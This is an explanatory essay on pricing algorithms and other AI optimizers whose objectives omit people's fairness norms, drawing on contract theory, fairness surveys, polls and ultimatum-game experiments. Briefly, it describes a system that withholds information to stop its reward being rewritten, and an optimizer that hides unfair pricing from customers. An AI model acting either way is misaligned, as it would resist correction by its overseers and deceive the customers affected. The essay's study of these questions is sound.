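# AI objectives that leave out people's sense of fairness: retaliation, lost trust and what to specify

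## What an objective leaves out when a system deals with people

A pricing algorithm is software that chooses what a shop charges. The shop's staff give it an objective, the quantity it should maximize, which is often revenue. Suppose a heat wave arrives when the shop has 100 electric fans in stock. At the usual $40, 180 people want one; at $60, exactly 100 do. The algorithm raises the price to $60 and every fan sells, bringing in $6,000 instead of $4,000. By the staff's objective, that is a complete success. But the objective doesn't account for regular customers' expectation that the shop won't exploit a heat wave, or for the fact that some of them will remember the price increase next year. When researchers in the 1980s asked people about a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels after a storm, most called it unfair.

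The algorithm is an optimizer, meaning any system that searches for the actions that score highest on its objective. A language-model agent (a chatbot's underlying model, set up to act as well as talk) is also an optimizer, and researchers have begun to test such agents on running businesses for profit. The other party to each deal is a counterparty, who may be a customer, a worker or a supplier. Counterparties have shared and mostly unwritten expectations, called implicit fairness norms, about what one party may do to the other. People who think someone has broken a norm may refuse the deal, take their business elsewhere, complain in public or press for a law. All of these responses count as retaliation, even if the people involved think of them only as shopping around.

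Economists study retaliation in its simplest form with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, say $10. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; if not, both get nothing. Both know the rules beforehand, and they usually play only once, so the responder gains nothing later from a reputation for toughness. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single cent, and a proposer who counted on that would offer one. Rejecting that offer costs the responder one cent and the proposer $9.99. A shop that posts a price is roughly in the proposer's position, except that its customers can often buy elsewhere and seldom know how large the sum being split is.

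### Dynamic, surge and personalized prices

The fan shop practises dynamic pricing, which means it changes a price as market conditions change. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found no agreed definition of the term. For its own study, *dynamic pricing* (2025), it used the term to mean rapid and frequent price adjustment in response to changing demand. Surge pricing is the form that raises a price when demand exceeds supply. The CMA's *Dynamic pricing tips for businesses* (2025) gives "surge" as another name for the whole practice, but the narrower sense is more useful because a price that falls when demand is low rarely upsets anybody.

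Personalized pricing means charging people different prices on the basis of data about them. The OECD's *Personalised pricing in the digital era* ties it to each consumer's willingness to pay. Critics call it surveillance pricing. *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?* (Novak, 2026) treats the two names as labels for one practice and explains that people who want a neutral word prefer "personalized". New York's statute, *Pricing* (New York State Senate, 2025), defines personalized algorithmic pricing as dynamic pricing by an algorithm that uses personal data, which makes it a subtype of dynamic pricing. That definition blurs a difference that matters for fairness. Under dynamic pricing, everyone who looks at noon sees $60, and the grievance is that the price was $40 yesterday. Personalized pricing shows two neighbours different prices at noon, so the grievance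 is about what the other is charged.

One argument for the $60 fan is that dynamic pricing can benefit buyers. The CMA found that it can do so when buyers can shift their purchase to a cheaper time, or when a high price draws in more supply, as when higher fares bring more drivers onto the road. For a one-off concert, it mostly brings the seller more revenue, and someone buying a fan in a heat wave is closer to the concertgoer. The practice is spreading. *This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026) reports a Bank of England survey in which 21% of firms used algorithms to adjust prices to demand, capacity or competitors, with 31% expected to do so within a year.

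### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Objectives sometimes omit things through carelessness, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that any instruction is normally incomplete. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the reward function assigns a value to every action in every state of the world. Misspecification is the gap between these assigned values and what the relevant people actually value. The paper includes the designer, the user and others whom the system affects among these people.

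An AI's objective can be compared to a contract between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. A complete contingent contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, and so align the agent's incentives with the principal's aims. People can rarely write one. They cannot foresee every state, or work out the best action in all those they do foresee. Some states leave no evidence that a court could check, and others are hard to describe clearly. Even without these problems, drafting the contract may cost more than it is worth. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match six causes of incomplete contracts with causes of misspecified rewards. The fan shop example is added here as an illustration.

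| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified | The same cause in the fan shop |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality: drafters cannot think of every contingency | Bounded rationality: designers miss side effects | Nobody thought about heat waves |
| Costly thinking and drafting | Costly engineering and design | Staff knew that goodwill matters but did not pay to measure it |
| Non-contractibility: nobody can describe a variable clearly or prove it to an enforcer | Non-implementability: the learning problem has no known solution | Sales data contain no variable for "taking advantage" |
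| Planned renegotiation | Planned iteration on the reward | The shop starts with revenue and means to revise it after a season |
| Planned completion by a third party in a dispute | Planned completion by a third party | The shop leaves hard cases to an outside adjudicator |
| Strategic behavior | Adversarial blinding; reward preservation | Staff withhold customers' postcodes from the algorithm on purpose |

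The parallel is loosest in the last row, and the paper concedes that designers do not bargain with machines the way parties bargain over terms. Adversarial blinding means hiding information from a learning system because this improves its performance in new settings. Reward preservation is more speculative. A system that predicts its reward will be rewritten might withhold information to keep the old one.

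If a large retailer's objective leaves out customers' sense of fairness, the reason is probably less ignorance than the cost of measuring it and the lack of a usable variable. Shopkeepers know without research that customers resent some price rises, but resentment is hard to detect in the data, while revenue is recorded exactly every day. The omission can do more harm than leaving a gap, according to a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite. When an agent has two tasks and the principal can measure only one, a strong reward for the measured task can pull effort away from the other, and the principal may do better with a weaker reward. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the incomplete-contract argument to language models and adds that translating complex human values into a reward function is hard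 regardless of how many situations it must cover.

Yet people routinely sign incomplete contracts and mostly get what they wanted. The paper explains why by comparing a robot with a human worker. The robot is rewarded for each box it carries across a room, and it learned the job with no obstacles in the way. If a vase now stands in its path, the robot goes straight through it, because breaking the vase doesn't change the reward. A human worker who is paid per box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases, walks around it.

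She does so because her contract contains an implied term, an unstated obligation that law or custom reads into an agreement. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it or lose the job, other people may hear about it, and she will probably feel ashamed. A robot given only the written terms faces none of these consequences. Adding a rule about vases would not fix the robot, because nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients, unless the vase were sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore reject giving the machine a list of a community's norms. They want systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count those actions as losses.

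For more than a century, courts have had to predict which missing terms the parties to a contract would have agreed to. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) traces the English line to *The Moorcock* (1889), in which a court inferred from a wharf agreement a duty to take reasonable care that the berth was safe, because the deal made no sense without one. Under a later test, a term belongs in the contract if both parties would have snapped "Oh, of course!" at an officious bystander who proposed it during negotiations. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, courts supply a term that is "reasonable in the circumstances", and its commentary directs judges to community standards of fairness only where the parties in fact had no agreement. Outside emergency price-gouging rules, usually only custom enforces a customer's feeling that $60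 is an unfair price for a fan, through lost sales and bad reviews.

The argument from the vase to the fan is missing a step, because the principal presumably wants the vase whole, while the norm about heat waves belongs to customers, who had no part in the instruction to maximize revenue. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) identifies this gap. It compares the implied authority of human agents with AI systems acting on imperfect objectives, and concludes that computer science has under-theorized the third parties who deal with an agent. One way to close the gap is to treat respect for the customers' norm as an implied term of the owner's instruction. A new sales assistant told to bring in as much money as possible would understand that the owner still cares what people think of the business. Some owners don't care, however, and their objective then matches what they want and is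 misspecified only from the customers' point of view.

Part of the 2018 argument is out of date, because language models can now supply many unwritten terms. Arbel and Hoffman hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Lay readers succeeded about half the time, practicing lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal and right about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual. Language models can also predict what people consider appropriate in everyday life. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate the appropriateness of behavior such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any single participant's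 own ratings were. The comparison favors the model a little, since it had to predict the average and the participants gave their own judgments.

That knowledge is weaker for other countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with survey ratings from 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. For the average scenario, the correlation between estimated and surveyed ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33. Prompts in local languages helped modestly. Neither study covered prices, so both are indirect evidence of how a model would judge the fan example.

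### Zero weight, wrong prediction, short window

An optimizer can break a fairness norm because its objective gives the norm no weight, because it predicts counterparties' reactions wrongly, or because its evaluation window, the period over which a reward or a test counts the results of an action, closes before they react. A small formula keeps these apart. Let the score of an action *a* be

score(*a*) = E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R_T] − *w* · V(*a*)

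where R₀ is revenue on the day of the action, R_T is revenue on the last day that counts, E is the system's expectation of the total, V(*a*) measures how badly the action breaks a norm, and *w* is the weight on that measure. With zero weight, *w* = 0. A wrong prediction corrupts E. A short window makes T too small.

In the fan example, the higher price earned an extra $2,000. If 25 offended customers leave, and each would have spent $100 at the shop over the next year, the shop loses $2,500, so the price rise costs it $500 overall. An algorithm that counts only the day's revenue still raises the price. So does one that counts the whole year but whose demand model omits the effect of this summer's price on next spring's customers. An algorithm that counts the whole year and has an accurate model keeps the price at $40, even though *w* is zero. If only 10 customers leave, the loss is $1,000,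 the shop still gains $1,000 overall from the rise, and only a positive *w* would hold the price down.

Objectives in published pricing work tend to have more than one of these features. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (Amma, 2026) simulates a market in which each seller's reward is revenue minus cost. It also measures fairness, but as the evenness of profits among the sellers, and it represents customers only as a demand curve.

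*High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks discounts for sales events at the fashion retailer Zalando. It maximizes long-term profit plus α times revenue, where staff choose α. Staff named customer acquisition and retention as a goal, but the objective covers it only indirectly, through revenue. "Long-term" profit includes what an unsold shoe could earn in later weeks, but the formula has no term for a customer who does not come back. In tests lasting 4 to 10 days, the system raised profit by about 6%. The tests showed no backlash, but they could hardly have detected any, because the company randomized articles and not customers. A shopper who left in annoyance would have bought less from both groups of articles, so the loss would largely have cancelled out in the comparison. Staff chose this design because they wanted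 to avoid price discrimination between customers and keep their pricing ethical, an implied requirement that the objective lacked.

The objective covers the shortest period, a single day, in a coupon system at a large American home-decor retailer. In *Personalized Promotions in Practice*, Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025) chose each customer's daily discount, from 10% to 20%, to maximize that day's expected revenue, a rule they call myopic. It raised revenue by 4.5% in a test on over 20 million customers, partly by sending small discounts to people who were going to buy anyway. But customers remember past offers, and those who had recently received a good coupon were less likely to buy. Although the model uses each customer's past coupons to predict the next day's purchase, the objective doesn't count how today's coupon affects next week's sales. Baek and colleagues also worked out the best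 long-run cycle of offers for a customer who remembers the best recent one. That approach covers a longer period but still leaves out what happens when two customers compare coupons.

An economist would object that *w* is unnecessary. If unfairness drives customers away, it costs money, so a good enough predictor with a long enough window would learn to follow the norm because doing so is profitable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield come close to this argument when they suggest that designers explore rewarding an AI system with the wider returns to which its task contributes. Their suggestion resembles economists' remedy for some incomplete contracts, which is to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears the consequences of every decision. *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025) takes a similar approach. Its buyers learn the price gap between two groups from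 public data and may disguise their group to get the lower price, so the seller narrows the gap to remove that incentive, and the measure of success is still lost revenue. Human managers seem to reason this way too. Lombardelli and Patel suggest that fear for their reputation may hold British firms back from these pricing tools more than technology does.

The objection holds only if offended customers behave like the 25 who leave rather than the 10. It also assumes that they notice. Most businesses the CMA spoke to do not expressly tell consumers that they use dynamic pricing, and for an optimizer that predicts retaliation well, avoiding notice could cost less than keeping the price at $40.

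## Surveys of what people call a fair price

Researchers can ask buyers whether they would resent the $60 fan. The snow-shovel finding comes from a survey of this kind, reported in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986). Between May 1984 and July 1985, interviewers telephoned randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver in the evening and asked each person no more than five questions about fairness. The calls lasted about ten minutes. Each question described something a firm had done, and the respondent rated it completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. The published figures merge these four answers into two. When two versions of a story differed in one detail, different people heard each version, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit the other.

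In the shovel story, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of 107 respondents, 82% called this unfair. People also objected when nobody was in need. In another story, Red Delicious apples are scarce but other apples are plentiful. A grocer receives the only shipment of Red Delicious, at the regular wholesale cost, and charges 25% more than usual. Of 102 respondents, 63% called the increase unfair.

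Respondents judged price increases quite differently when the seller's costs had risen. When the wholesale price of lettuce went up by 30 cents a head and a grocer charged customers 30 cents more, 79% of 101 respondents found it acceptable. Three-quarters of 151 respondents accepted a landlord raising the rent to cover higher costs, even though the tenant lived on a fixed income and would have to move, so the norm has little to do with charity.

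### The reference transaction and dual entitlement

Kahneman and colleagues explain these answers with the reference transaction, the past or usual price and terms against which people judge a new price. For a regular customer or a sitting tenant, the reference price is normally the last price paid, and for a newcomer it is the going market rate. The firm's usual profit on such a deal is its reference profit. They infer a norm of dual entitlement, in which customers are entitled to the reference price and firms to their reference profit. Under this norm, a firm may not raise its profit by taking away a customer's usual terms, but it may worsen those terms to protect a profit under threat. The table gives each side's gain or loss compared with the reference transaction.

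| What the firm does | Customer or worker | Firm | Called it unfair | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm | Loses $5 | Gains $5 | 82% | 107 |
| Raises lettuce by 30 cents when its cost rises by 30 cents | Loses 30 cents | No change | 21% | 101 |
| Keeps a table at $200 when its cost falls by $20 | No change | Gains $20 | 47% | 100 |
| Cuts a $200 table by $20 when its cost falls by $40 | Gains $20 | Gains $20 | 21% | 102 |
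| Cuts wages by 5% while making money, because jobs are scarce | Loses 5% | Gains | 77% | 195 |
| Cuts wages by 5% while losing money | Loses 5% | Reduces its loss | 32% | 195 |

In symbols, let *p*₀ and *c*₀ be the usual price and the usual cost of one item, and *p*₁ and *c*₁ the new ones. Most people call the new price unfair when

*p*₁ > *p*₀ and *p*₁ − *c*₁ > *p*₀ − *c*₀

which means that the customer pays more than usual and the firm also earns more than usual on the sale. Both are true of the shovel. The lettuce buyer pays more, but the grocer earns no more. The table maker who keeps the $20 saving earns more, but the buyer still pays $200. That case divided people almost evenly, so the firm's right to keep a saving is much less secure than its right to pass on a cost. It still counts against a simpler theory, that people want prices to equal cost plus a customary markup. On that theory,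 a large majority should have condemned the table maker.

Whether people think a price is fair can depend heavily on whether the firm profits from it. In one survey question, a store has been sold out of Cabbage Patch dolls for a month when, a week before Christmas, the staff find one in a storeroom and auction it to customers over the loudspeaker. Of 101 respondents, 74% called the auction unfair. When the proceeds were to go to UNICEF, 21% called it unfair. The winner pays a high price in both versions, so most of the objection was to the store's profiting from the sale.

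Respondents tended to think that a current employee was entitled to their existing wage but that a replacement was not. In one survey question, a photocopying shop pays its one employee $9 an hour, and after a local factory closes, similar shops hire reliable workers for $7. Of the respondents, 83% thought it unfair to cut the employee's wage to $7, but 73% thought it acceptable to pay a replacement $7 if the employee left. People use the existing wage as a reference because it is normal, whether or not it was ever just, and they can come to see terms they at first resented as normal too.

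One question comes close to personalized pricing. A landlord learns that a tenant is unlikely to move because they have taken a job very near the house, and adds $40 a month to the planned rent. Of 157 respondents, 91% called this unfair, a larger share than objected to the shovel price increase. Like a personalized pricing algorithm, the landlord uses information about one person to estimate what that person will accept.

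A revenue objective also fits the dual entitlement norm badly. Revenue is price times quantity, so it does not include the wholesale cost of a fan. If that cost rose by $20, customers would probably accept a $60 fan, but an algorithm that maximizes revenue would leave the price where it was. In a heat wave, with the cost unchanged, the same algorithm would charge $60, which customers resent. A profit objective does respond to costs, but it does not include the usual price, which a system needs to distinguish an increase that covers a higher cost, as with the lettuce, from one that takes advantage of higher demand, as with the shovel.

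Giving an AI system the usual price is hard, because what people treat as usual depends partly on how the price is presented. When a dealer who had been selling a popular car at list price added $200 during a shortage, 71% of respondents called it unfair. When the dealer had been selling at $200 below list and went back to list price, only 42% did, although buyers faced the same $200 increase. Wages show the same effect. With no inflation, 62% called a 7% pay cut unfair. With 12% inflation, only 22% called a 5% raise unfair, although it leaves workers about equally worse off. A system could exploit this by setting a high list price and discounting from it. The survey doesn't show whether customers would then feel better treated or merely take longer to object.

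### Repetitions in other countries

The Toronto and Vancouver surveys cover only two cities in the 1980s. *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* (Eyster, Madarász and Michaillat, 2020) reviews later studies from other countries. Frey and Pommerehne (1993) surveyed 1,750 households in Switzerland and Germany. Shiller, Boycko and Korobov (1991) compared 391 people in Russia, which was then leaving central planning, with 361 in the United States. In all four countries, people disliked price rises that widened the seller's markup. A later survey of 307 Dutch people also found that they considered price rises fair when costs had risen, but unfair when demand had.

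People might object to a price increase after a snowstorm only because it profits from hardship, and not mind an increase in ordinary times. Maxwell (1995) asked 72 students at a Florida university about both cases. When the increase involved hardship, 86% called it unfair, compared with 69% when it followed an ordinary rise in demand. Hardship made the increase seem less fair, but most students objected even without it. Price-gouging laws in most American states are narrower than this norm because they apply only in emergencies, though they too exempt increases that reflect higher costs.

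Evidence on savings supports the 1986 account less well. In a 1991 study, 189 American business students read about a store that raised the price of a rug from $200 to $220 when its cost rose by $20. The cost then fell back. On a scale from −3 to +3, the students rated keeping the price at $220 at −0.4 and returning to $200 at +2.3. In Konow's survey (2001), respondents thought a table maker whose materials became $20 cheaper should cut the price from $150 to $138, passing on $12 of the saving. Keeping a saving is perhaps best described as tolerable. A store that has just justified a higher price by a rising cost has a weak claim to the difference when the cost falls again.

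Respondents learn the firm's costs from these stories, but real customers rarely know them. Eyster and colleagues argue that people who see a higher price attribute too much of the increase to a higher markup. Their evidence includes a survey of 362 people in New Jersey, who imagined that all prices and incomes had risen by 25% in six months, including the price of an armchair they had planned to buy. Although nothing had changed in real terms, 38% said they would be less likely to buy the armchair and only 7% said more likely. If they are right, a retailer can follow dual entitlement exactly and still look greedy unless it explains its costs.

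### Which price differences people accept

Charging two people different prices for the same thing became much easier once shops moved online. *Does everyone have a price?* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) reports surveys of representative samples of Dutch adults in April 2016 (1,233 people) and November 2016 (1,202 people). The questions avoided the word "discrimination". In April, respondents were told that web shops can adjust prices using data about a visitor, so two people visiting at the same time may see different prices for the same product. More than 80% thought this to some degree unfair, and over 72% leaned toward banning it, although 57% said they had never experienced it. When the question described a discount based on a person's online behavior, about 65% still found it unacceptable. The answers were much the same whether the respondent or somebody else would get the discount,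 which self-interest alone does not easily explain.

In November the researchers described fifteen practices and asked people to rate how acceptable each was on a seven-point scale. Net acceptability is the share who answered 6 or 7 minus the share who answered 1 or 2. The table shows eleven of the fifteen practices.

| Practice | Net acceptability |
|---|---|
| Supermarket discount for loyalty-card holders | +32% |
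| Student discount | +27% |
| DVD dearer in its first six months | −2% |
| Market vendor asks less of people who look poor | −22% |
| Holiday cottages dearer in school holidays | −25% |
| Umbrellas dearer in the rain, almost sold out | −44% |
| Umbrellas dearer in the rain, plenty left | −47% |
| Supermarket dearer in a street with very high rents | −48% |
| Airline raises fares when a flight is almost full | −56% |
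| McDonald's dearer at the airport, though costs are no higher | −58% |
| Hotel site charges Apple users more and others less | −75% |

Respondents judged a higher umbrella price almost the same whether few umbrellas were left or plenty, which would puzzle an economist. When few are left, a higher price at least directs them to the people who will pay most for them, whereas when there are plenty, it mainly moves money to the seller. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius connect this with another finding by Kahneman's team, on scarce sports tickets. Most people thought a queue was the fairest way to allocate the tickets, some preferred a lottery, and only 4% chose an auction.

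Several explanations each fit some of the fifteen cases. People are more accepting of anything called a discount, and they judge sellers more harshly when customers are captive, like travelers past airport security or parents tied to school holidays. Secrecy seems to matter too, but shoppers like loyalty cards even though they cannot see what other cardholders pay. The researchers find exceptions to every explanation, and fifteen cases are too few to separate the explanations with a regression.

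The supermarket in the expensive street is hard to reconcile with dual entitlement, because its higher prices follow its costs. One way to reconcile the two is to ask which price people treat as usual. A shopper can compare the price with last month's, or with what the same supermarket charges a few streets away. Kahneman and colleagues warned that disputes would arise wherever people could point to more than one reference price. A chain that sets prices store by store gives its customers many such comparisons.

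The norm also varies widely between markets. On the list, DVDs, cottages, umbrellas and flights all cost more when demand is high, but their scores range from −2% to −56%. Familiarity alone doesn't explain the differences, because airlines had been raising fares on full flights for decades and people still disliked it. Ten years later, according to ABC News' *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (2026), Americans are used to changing prices for flights, hotel rooms and rides, but the prospect of algorithms setting everyday prices makes them angry. People may keep buying plane tickets without approving of the pricing, because every airline does it, but a grocer who copied the airlines could not count on customers to tolerate it.

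### Polls from 2025 and 2026

The most useful recent poll is Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026), because it asked the same people about four pricing methods in nearly the same words. The research center NORC interviewed a nationally representative sample of 2,272 American adults between February 5 and 16, 2026. The questions described ways theme parks might price the same type of ticket, then asked, "Do you think it is fair for theme parks to set prices this way?"

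Opinion was divided on dynamic pricing. When prices depend on how busy the park expects to be, 39% called them fair and 47% unfair. When prices depend on when the visitor buys, 43% called them fair and 41% unfair. Far fewer people thought personalized prices were fair. Only 16% thought it fair to base the price on what the buyer had spent at the parks before, and 6% thought it fair to use "personal information, such as race, income, or where they live". None of the questions mentioned AI or algorithms, so people objected without being prompted to think of a machine setting the price.

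The mention of race probably lowered the last figure, but it can't be the only reason the figure was low. In 2024, YouGov defined personalized pricing for Britons without mentioning race. It listed factors such as location, type of phone, credit rating and shopping habits, and said that prices might go up or down. Only 9% called the practice fair for theme-park tickets.

Other polls agree when the question is about two buyers paying different prices. Ipsos' *People are not fans of dynamic pricing* reports that 78% of Americans think every buyer should pay the same, while about six in ten think the price should stay the same whenever people buy. In Consumer Reports' *AES September 2025* (2025), 72% of 386 recent users of Instacart, a grocery-delivery service, said it should not charge users different prices for any reason. Groundwork Collaborative's *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations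 to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (2026) reports that 80% of voters favor one price for all. Groundwork campaigns against surveillance pricing, but its figure is close to the one from Ipsos. It also reports that 72% would accept smaller discounts on average in exchange for equal prices. This suggests that people want equal prices for reasons beyond hoping to pay less, though respondents did not have to give up an actual discount.

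A poll that worded the question differently got different results. In December 2025 the polling firm Talker Research asked 2,000 Americans to compare personalized with fixed pricing, and 37% called personalized pricing less fair, 30% more fair and 33% about the same. The phrase "personalized pricing" is abstract and may suggest special offers. The Consumer Reports question stated that the same ticket on the same day would cost people different amounts. Many respondents are also new to the idea. Lake Research Partners' *Key Findings from Focus Groups on Surveillance Pricing* (2026), a memo for an advocacy group, describes three online groups held that April. Some participants recognized dynamic pricing from flights, hotels and ride apps, but almost nobody knew that companies could set prices from personal data. Opinions formed on the spot will depend heavily on the wording. A designer fitting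 the term V(*a*), which measures how badly an action breaks a norm, could therefore get quite different values from two polls taken two months apart.

### What people say they would do

Disapproval affects an optimizer's own score only if it leads to lost sales. In Kahneman and colleagues' sample, 68% said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one had raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. Forty years later, 66% of Talker Research's respondents said they would stop shopping at a retailer that had charged them more because of their personal data.

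Neither figure is a forecast, because people can make a threat in a survey without having to carry it out. Some of the threats in the Talker survey may not be about fairness either. There, 66% said they would leave, but only 37% found personalized pricing less fair than fixed pricing. At least 29% would therefore leave over a practice they don't call less fair, perhaps because they don't want to pay more.

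Evidence on whether perceived unfairness reduces a firm's sales is thin and mixed. Eyster and colleagues cite survey and laboratory work by Piron and Fernandez (1995), in which customers who found a firm's actions unfair tended to buy less from it. An earlier study, *All's not fair in pricing* (Urbany, Madden and Dickson, 1989), asked bank customers about a new fee at cash machines. According to Eyster and colleagues, the sample was 40 people and the fee 25 cents. The fee was called fair by 58% when the bank had a cost to justify it and by 29% when it did not, as dual entitlement predicts. Of those who thought it unfair, 52% said they would switch banks, against 35% of the others. Eyster and colleagues count this as evidence that unfair treatment drives customers away, but with so few people such a gap can easily arise by chance, and Urbany and colleagues reported no significant relation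 between fairness and the intention to switch. Many who resented the fee would stay because changing banks was too much trouble, while others who thought it fair would leave because the charges would add up.

Surveys are also poor at measuring how much unfairness people will tolerate. Kahneman and colleagues asked respondents about a hypothetical grocery chain that charged 5% more in a town where it had no competition, and 76% called this unfair. Other respondents were told the difference was 10% or 15%, and their answers did not differ significantly. If a pricing system were choosing between $45 and $60 for a fan, such answers would indicate that people consider both prices unfair, but not which price would lose more customers.

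The fan shop's price rise brings in an extra $2,000 on the day but loses $100 for each customer who leaves, so it reduces revenue overall if more than 20 leave. If buyers behaved as the drugstore respondents said they would, 68 of the 100 people who paid $60 would leave, and the shop would be $4,800 worse off. If more than 80 resented the price but came back, as the bank customers did after the fee, the algorithm's choice would still increase revenue.

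## Laboratory experiments on rejecting and punishing unfair offers

Rejecting an offer in an ultimatum game costs the responder real money, unlike making a threat in a survey. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first such experiment, in which 21 pairs of players divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, seven of the 21 proposers offered half, and the average offer was 37%. A week later, players who already knew the game offered 32% on average, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) mentions one responder who turned down 1.20 marks out of 4.

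Oosterbeek and colleagues combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. The sums were mostly small, with a median of $10. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, report that responders almost always accept offers of 40% to 50%, and that acceptance drops quickly toward zero below 20%. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, report a lower rejection rate for industrial societies, where responders reject offers below 20% about 40% to 60% of the time.

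Fair offers can therefore be profitable. Suppose the sum is $10 and half of all responders would reject $1.50. A proposer who offers $1.50 keeps $8.50 if the responder accepts, an average of only $4.25. Responders almost always accept $4, which leaves the proposer $6. Güth and Kocher conclude that a proposer earns most by offering either 40% or half. A selfish optimizer that predicted responders well would make much the same offer as a fair-minded person, as the economist who sees no need for a separate weight on fairness would expect.

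Some of the generosity isn't strategic, though. In the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, people still give away about 28% on average, according to a meta-analysis by Engel (2011) cited in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019). An optimizer with no weight on fairness would give the recipient nothing. The gap between 28% and 40% is a rough measure of what the fear of rejection adds.

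### The sum, the culture and the proposer's alternatives

Rejecting an offer of 20% of $10 costs a responder only $2. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) tested sums in Indian villages from 20 rupees ($0.41) to 20,000 rupees ($410), about a year's income. They set up the game to encourage low offers, because proposers otherwise make too few of them to study. Responders rejected the same percentage less often when the sum was large. According to an outline of the paper, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders still rejected more than a quarter of the offers at 2,000 rupees, about a month's income, but only one in 24 at 20,000 rupees.

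The exact rate is uncertain because there were only 24 offers, but Oosterbeek and colleagues also found fewer rejections when the sums were larger. Proposers seem to respond less to the sum than responders do. In the Indian villages, proposers offered a smaller share as the sum rose. But Larney and colleagues combined 31 studies of the two games and found that the sum had almost no effect on ultimatum offers. If these results carry over to prices, people will be least likely to resist unfair prices when they have the most to lose. Nearly all the Canadians surveyed condemned the landlord who exploited a tenant's new job nearby, but the tenant would probably still have signed the lease.

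Until the late 1990s, almost all the players were university students. Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers, with a day or two's wages at stake. Average offers ranged from 26% to 58%, whereas in industrial societies they are usually close to 44%. The table shows some of the groups.

| Group | Average offer | Offers rejected | Offers of 20% or less rejected |
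|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza, Tanzania (small camp) | 27% | 8 of 29 | 5 of 16 |
| Hadza, Tanzania (big camp) | 40% | 5 of 26 | 4 of 5 |
| Tsimané, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 8 |

People apparently played the game the way they handled similar situations at home. Aché hunters leave their kill at the edge of the camp for everyone to share, and 94% of the Aché offered more than 40% of the stake, although no responder rejected an offer. Many Hadza hunters share meat only because they fear gossip and ostracism, and the Hadza made low offers and rejected many of them. The Au and Gnau rejected offers above half nearly as often as low ones. In their societies, a person who accepts a large gift must repay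 it whenever the giver chooses.

Differences in how much people relied on markets and how much they gained from working together explained 68% of the variation in average offers between societies. Age, sex and relative wealth had no significant effect. Comparisons between rich countries are less clear. Roth and colleagues (1991) found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and Buchan and colleagues (1999) found the reverse. Oosterbeek and colleagues found no significant differences in offers between world regions, though responders in Asia rejected more often than those in the United States.

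In most of the small-scale societies, proposers offered more than would have earned them the most money. A profit-maximizing system would learn to offer the Tsimané next to nothing. Henrich and Henrich report in *Fairness Without Punishment* that most villagers in the Yasawa Islands of Fiji accepted offers of zero, so the system would learn to do the same there. A system that inferred people's norms from their refusals would conclude that these villagers had no norms about fair offers.

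Responders also consider what else the proposer could have done. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) let proposers choose between only two ways of dividing ten units. Responders rejected an 8–2 division most often when the proposer could have chosen 5–5, and much less often when the only other choice would have given the responder nothing. Güth and Kocher describe a similar pattern in three-player games, where concern for equality weakens if no equal division is possible. Offers also depend on how the proposer got the role. When players bid for the roles and proposers paid about twice as much as responders, proposers offered about a third of the sum.

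Responders can also be more lenient when a proposer doesn't know how an offer affects them. In an experiment by Conrads and Irlenbusch (2013) that Güth and Kocher review, proposers could avoid learning what the responder would get, and responders then accepted almost every offer. A manager who lets software set prices can similarly plead ignorance, though customers may be less forgiving.

### Low wages and low effort

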